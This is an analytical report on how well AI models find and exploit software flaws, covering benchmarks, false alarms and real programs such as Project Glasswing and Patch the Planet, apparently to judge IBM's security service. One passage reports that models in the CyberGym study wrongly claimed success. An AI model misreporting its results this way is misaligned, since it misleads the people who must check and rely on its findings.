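OpenAI ran most of these tests itself. Irregular, a company that specializes in testing AI models for offensive security skills, also published results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's main test, which uses real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This supports OpenAI's claim of a large improvement, although Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

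Government testing has produced less public evidence about these models. In June, OpenAI said it was working with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before release, but gave no results.

The two academic papers from 2026 are more useful, because they explain their methods in detail and cover GPT-5.5, the model IBM probably started with. They aren't entirely independent of the industry either, since employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google co-wrote the ExploitGym paper. The academics designed its benchmark and experiments, though.

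Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) use 920 flaws from 139 projects in a newer academic benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E*, to test whether a model can find a flaw, trigger it and then write the patch. They argue that earlier tests don't cover this full cycle.

### Performance on unfamiliar code

A model may do well on old public flaws because its training data included them. The 2025 CyberGym paper compared four models' results on flaws published before and after their training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference. However, the models solved few of the tasks overall and the samples of later flaws were small, so the comparison could have missed a difference.

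In OpenAI's own results from September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of building attacks on V8. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on the new version. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell even further, from 78.5% to 5.5%, though OpenAI says this was partly due to a limit on the number of steps and that the model reached 11.5% with looser limits.

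Memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, and 20 is a small sample. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, which it can't have learned from public reports. Still, a client whose code has never been public shouldn't expect a model to score as well on it as on famous old flaws.

CyberGym also had two models search the latest versions of 431 open-source projects for flaws, without describing any to the models. The researchers checked the resulting crashes by hand. GPT-5 caused 56, from which they confirmed 22 separate, previously unknown flaws. GPT-4.1 caused 16, from which they confirmed seven.

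This experiment is much closer to IBM's service than the main benchmark is. It shows that even a model from 2025 could find new flaws in code that Google's service had already tested heavily. Today's models would presumably find many more. The experiment doesn't show how many flaws the 2025 model missed, because nobody knows how many there were. The other 34 crashes weren't necessarily false alarms, since several crashes can have the same cause.

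### Why the scores say little about false alarms

Every task in CyberGym and SEC-bench Pro contains a flaw, so neither benchmark tests whether a model can recognize safe code or penalizes it for reporting flaws that don't exist. In the CyberGym study, Wang and colleagues saw models wrongly claim success. The benchmark counts this like any other failure, but in a report to an IBM client it would be a false positive that somebody has to investigate.

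The best evidence on wrong findings comes from Lee and colleagues, who checked whether each crash really came from the flaw in question:

| Model and target | Tasks with a crash | Tasks with the right flaw | Share of crashes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on V8 | 58 | 49 | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 on Linux | 116 | 106 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on V8 | 42 | 23 | 45% |

These results show that a crash alone is weak proof and that the number of wrong findings varies a lot between models. They aren't quite false-positive rates, because some of the wrong crashes may have come from other real bugs.

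Stricter rules can reject correct solutions. Lee and colleagues also tried a rule like CyberGym's, which requires the repaired program to run cleanly. It rejected 204 of 464 correct solutions across all the models, sometimes because the repaired program stopped for an unrelated reason. Their AI judge, which reads the evidence from all three versions of the program, rejected 13 correct solutions and accepted four wrong ones.

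That result is encouraging for AI validation, but the judge was given a description of the flaw and a repaired version of the program. IBM's service has neither when it looks for undiscovered flaws in a client's code. The Tencent study of scanner alerts is a better guide to false alarms in a company's own code because it included both real and false alerts. However, it measured how well models filter a scanner's alerts, not how well they search for flaws themselves.

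### How much depends on the software around the model

A model's score depends on how much time it has, which tools it can use and how many copies work together. GPT-5.6 Sol's SEC-bench Pro score rose from 71.2% to 74.3% in a setting that runs four agents in parallel by default. Claude Opus 4.6 finished only 36 of its 103 V8 tasks within 90 minutes, but it solved 61% of those it finished, compared with 48% for GPT-5.5. The tasks it finished may have been easier, so this doesn't prove that it is the better model. Still, a service without a strict time limit might choose a different model than a service that has to finish quickly.

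The model's ability to run code may matter most for IBM. In SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.5 could try an input, look at the result and try again, and it needed 1,563 test runs to solve 49 V8 tasks, about 32 per solved task. If IBM's harness only lets the model read the client's code, these benchmark scores are a poor guide to its performance.

Using several models also increases the number of tasks solved. On SpiderMonkey, GPT-5.5 solved 46 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 29. They had only 20 in common, so together they solved 55. This supports IBM's "multi-model approach", but running two models costs more. In the academic ExploitGym study, GPT-5.5 took an average of 70 minutes and about $35 per task, and most of those attempts failed.

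Experts told CyberScoop that AI systems still need substantial human guidance and supporting software to find and exploit flaws as intended. IBM's consultants could therefore improve considerably on the model's results, for example by pointing it at the right part of an application or discarding weak findings. Badly designed supporting software could make the results worse.

### The kinds of flaws in the tests

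CyberGym covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, and the other two benchmarks concentrate on low-level flaws in similar programs. These flaws are common and dangerous in browsers and operating systems. But banks and insurers write many of their own applications in languages such as Java, which prevent most memory errors. Those applications are more likely to have flaws such as a missing permission check, as in the earlier example of a shop that lets one customer open another's invoices. A program with that flaw doesn't crash, so a benchmark that looks for crashes can't detect it.

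A newer OpenAI test comes closer to this kind of software. It measures web penetration testing, in which authorized testers attack a website to find its weaknesses. GPT-6 Cyber had a recall of 40.3% and GPT-6 Astra 32%, according to ETV Bharat. If recall here means the share of known flaws found, as it usually does, even OpenAI's specialized model missed about six in ten, and the figure doesn't count false alarms. IBM's service might miss fewer flaws because it can read the source code, which penetration testers often can't.

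## Results from real use

By early December 2026, IBM had published no client names, case studies, flaw counts or repair times for its application security service. Its earnings figures are too broad to show how the service is performing. For the third quarter, IBM (2026) reported consulting revenue of $5.3 billion, the same as a year earlier, and divided it into only two lines of business. A new service with a few dozen clients wouldn't noticeably change totals that large, so flat revenue isn't evidence that the service is failing.

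The service has been running for less than six months, which is a short time to judge it. The closest evidence of what such models achieve outside tests comes from totals that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their own programs. Those programs involved different software and staff, and often another company's model, so the totals indicate only what IBM's clients might achieve.

### Codex Security

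Codex Security is OpenAI's tool for finding and repairing flaws. Companies can run it on their private code, so it is fairly similar to IBM's service. OpenAI released an early version in March, and by June 22 the tool had scanned more than 30 million commits, or saved changes to code, in over 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had automatically judged over 500,000 to be fixed.

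The smaller number is better evidence, because someone who marks a finding as fixed has usually read it and decided that it needed a repair, though a busy developer can also close a finding just to clear a list. OpenAI doesn't explain how the automatic check works. If the system rescans the code and counts the flaws it no longer finds, the total would include real flaws that the model missed the second time, as well as code that a developer deleted for some other reason. OpenAI labels the larger figure "Fixed findings" in a graphic that doesn't mention how it was reached.

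The 70,000 repairs average about two per codebase. OpenAI doesn't say how serious the findings were or how many there were in total, so the share that customers acted on is unknown.

The developers of curl, a data-transfer program, used Codex Security and two other AI tools, and merged 200 to 300 bug fixes as a result over eight to ten months, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026). The confirmed vulnerabilities among them led to about a dozen public advisories. @IT doesn't say how many came from OpenAI's tool.

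### Patch the Planet

Patch the Planet, which OpenAI announced on the same day as the partner program, also resembles IBM's service in that outside specialists run the models. OpenAI founded it with Trail of Bits, a security research firm. The firm's engineers use OpenAI's models to look for flaws in open-source projects, then check the findings and write fixes, all at no charge to the projects.

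The first sprint lasted five days and covered 19 projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Maintainers had accepted 37. The firm also filed 51 public issues, 19 of which had been closed with a fix. These counts leave out flaws that the engineers reported privately, as many projects require, but include work that fixed no flaw, such as new features and a clearer confirmation message for administrators. Trail of Bits thinks its best contributions may not have been bug or security fixes.

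The larger claim, of "hundreds" of discoveries, is vaguer. In one post, OpenAI describes them as issues "for review", so some may turn out to be false alarms. In another post published the same day, it describes them as security issues that Trail of Bits had identified.

GPT-5.5-Cyber built an automated testing setup for a heavily reviewed software library in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimates that the same work would have taken one of its experts two to three weeks. Nobody checked the estimate by building the setup by hand, but the firm does this work professionally and is well placed to judge.

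OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that frontier models "produce a high volume of false positives" and that Trail of Bits engineers manually reviewed every security issue before a maintainer saw it. Trail of Bits adds that models without guidance tend to rate everything as critical. In one case, written explanations of what a project does and doesn't treat as a threat dramatically reduced false positives. An IBM client could probably improve its results by supplying a similar document, and it should ask whether IBM's staff also check every finding.

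By early November the program had grown to 72 codebases. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* lists 2,055 reported issues, 472 accepted patches and 207 more awaiting a decision. One maintainer quoted there says the team found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, after a professional audit the year before and many AI scans by other people. Trail of Bits chose the quotes, so they show how well the program can work but may not be typical.

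### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has published much more detailed figures than OpenAI. The best-known is a projection in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software. The model had rated 6,202 of its own findings as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094, or 62.4%, at that level of severity. Anthropic applied that percentage to all 6,202 to get the projection.

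The projection holds only if the unchecked findings are as likely to be real as the checked ones. If the reviewers started with the most convincing cases, the true number is lower. When Anthropic published the figure in May, it had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

On November 2, Anthropic (2026) gave new totals for flaws of every severity found by all its models. Of 37,966 candidate flaws, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, including 3,225 that no outside firm had checked, and knew of 629 patches. These totals don't show how many of the projected 3,900 have since been confirmed or fixed.

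According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94.2% confirmation rate includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer won't fix, perhaps because no attacker could normally reach the code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

Security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low number of patches in June. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it "a big problem" that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic now publishes details once a flaw's disclosure period ends. It also keeps a public ledger of coded fingerprints of its findings, so outsiders can later check that a finding hasn't changed since Anthropic recorded it.

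In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 entries in the ledger marked as fixed, against 1,654 duplicates. The ledger may lag behind Anthropic's main count of 629 patches, but the gap makes both numbers harder to trust. Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which is too harsh because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. A fairer comparison is 629 patches for 5,087 reports, or about 12%.

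Anthropic's partners also used the model on their own software. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. It considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, though Anthropic doesn't give the rate.

### Other OpenAI partners

OpenAI's website has less evidence of results from its partners. OpenAI says that Palo Alto Networks uses its models to find weaknesses, test whether attackers could exploit them and decide what to fix first. It says SentinelOne's experts use the models to analyze risky code, malware and signs of a break-in. Both services sound similar to parts of IBM's, but OpenAI gives no figures for customers, flaws or errors for either. The website has no entry for Accenture or IBM.

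Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. The figure covers Palo Alto Networks' own products and comes from Anthropic's program, so it isn't a result of the service that uses OpenAI's models.

OpenAI describes one case of direct use by organizations under threat. After attacks on US water systems, it offered states and utilities free access and technical help, and it says teams reviewed code and confirmed fixes without interrupting water service. OpenAI doesn't name any utility or say how many flaws the teams fixed.

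### What maintainers say about AI-written reports

Maintainers have to check each report, so they are better judges of quality than the companies that sell the models. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 because of a flood of poor AI-written reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told the magazine that the problem changed in the spring, when maintainers began to receive large numbers of real findings.

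Real findings also take time to handle. Security reports and enquiries to the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what happened when curl asked for more. OSS Scanner is a service that Anthropic launched in October to scan open-source projects on request, and it leaves much of the checking to maintainers. On November 5 it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, and the team's verdicts were as follows:

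| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backward, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, only 11% described real vulnerabilities, far below Anthropic's 94.2%, but 41 (91%) described real bugs. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a vulnerability. Anthropic's rate includes real flaws that a maintainer would consider outside the project's concerns, while curl had recently become stricter about what it accepts as even a low-severity vulnerability. Anthropic had also rated 44 of the 45 as low severity.

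Stenberg considers the reports high quality but far too long and "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. No user had ever run into most of the problems, and he may reconsider curl's participation if the findings remain this trivial. A company that hired IBM would face the same difficulty if only five of the 45 reports it received mattered, unless IBM's consultants had sorted them first.

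### Has the bottleneck moved to patching?

OpenAI claimed in June that the bottleneck had shifted from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. It had a commercial reason to say so, since it launched automatic patching tools the same day. The public figures do show a large backlog.

| Reports, with date in 2026 | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet, public issues (June) | 51 | 19 | 37% |
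| Patch the Planet, all issues (early November) | 2,055 | 472 | 23% |
| Anthropic, high and critical flaws (May 22) | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Anthropic, all severities (November 2) | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Anthropic's scan of curl, real bugs only (November 18) | 41 | about 30 | 73% |

Some developers had months to respond and others had days, so the rows aren't a ranking. Patch the Planet is the strongest evidence for OpenAI's claim. Trail of Bits lists 1,376 issues as confirmed but unpatched, even though OpenAI pays experts to write patches.

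At Anthropic the worst delay comes earlier. In October the company said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By November, outside firms had reviewed only 17% of its candidates. Trail of Bits also says the hard part is now everything after discovery, including confirming a flaw, judging its severity and writing a patch the maintainer will accept. This broader claim fits the evidence better than OpenAI's. It also suggests that the validation IBM promises would address a real shortage, if IBM does it well.

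Patching speed depends largely on who owns the code. OpenAI cites research which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that efforts to secure open source by reporting flaws will probably fail if they ignore whether projects can respond. Some small teams still patch very quickly. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of a private report from Trail of Bits.

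Companies that own their code can fix flaws faster than most volunteers. Anthropic said in May that business customers had used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and it attributed the speed partly to customers fixing their own code. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November release, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). IBM's clients also own the code the service examines, so the 12% in the table is probably too pessimistic for them, though few have nearly as many staff as Microsoft.

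A patch from Microsoft helps only after customers install it. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), Red Hat executive Gunnar Hellekson estimates that the largest US companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical vulnerability. Red Hat sells a remedy for slow patching, but his estimate is close to the 43-day median in the Data Breach Investigations Report.

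The number of findings is still growing. In October, an automated scan of the Linux kernel by OpenAI found thousands of suspected bugs, most of which OpenAI reproduced, according to an earlier Hackaday column. OpenAI is submitting patches with its reports, which should help, but kernel developers still have to review each one.

### Comparisons, missed flaws and harm avoided

Measuring how much a model adds would require examining similar code for the same amount of time with and without it, and none of these programs has published such a comparison. The closest comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic doesn't say whether Mozilla spent the same effort on both searches.

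The order in which a project uses its tools also affects how many bugs each one finds. Other AI tools found more bugs in curl than Mythos Preview did, but Stenberg points out that they were used first, when more easy bugs were left. At Mozilla, the newer model was used second and still found far more, which makes its result more impressive. A client that tries IBM's service on an application nobody has examined closely should expect a long list of findings, but would probably get one from several other tools too.

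Few error rates are available, and they cover only false alarms. OpenAI gives no error rates for Codex Security or Patch the Planet. A company could measure missed flaws by planting known ones in a copy of an application and counting how many the model finds. IBM could do this for a client during one of the trial evaluations it offers.

The harm avoided is even harder to measure. Hackaday reports that the public catalog of known flaws gained roughly 95,000 entries in 2026, of which only about 200 are on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used. Garrity traced 442 catalog entries to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. In an August interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), he said that the number of exploited flaws wasn't growing each year, although the number of recorded flaws had risen sharply.

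Garrity takes the low rate of exploitation as a sign of hype, and it is good evidence that most newly found flaws are not dangerous in practice. But flaws that developers fix before attackers learn of them also go unexploited, so a successful program would produce a low rate too. The rate alone can't show how many attacks the program prevented.

In one case, OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.5 during safety tests to find a vulnerability in Firefox. Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers break into popular software for prizes. According to OpenAI, five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, and nobody broke into the browser at the event. The teams that withdrew had presumably been relying on the same flaw and already knew how to exploit it before Mozilla fixed it.
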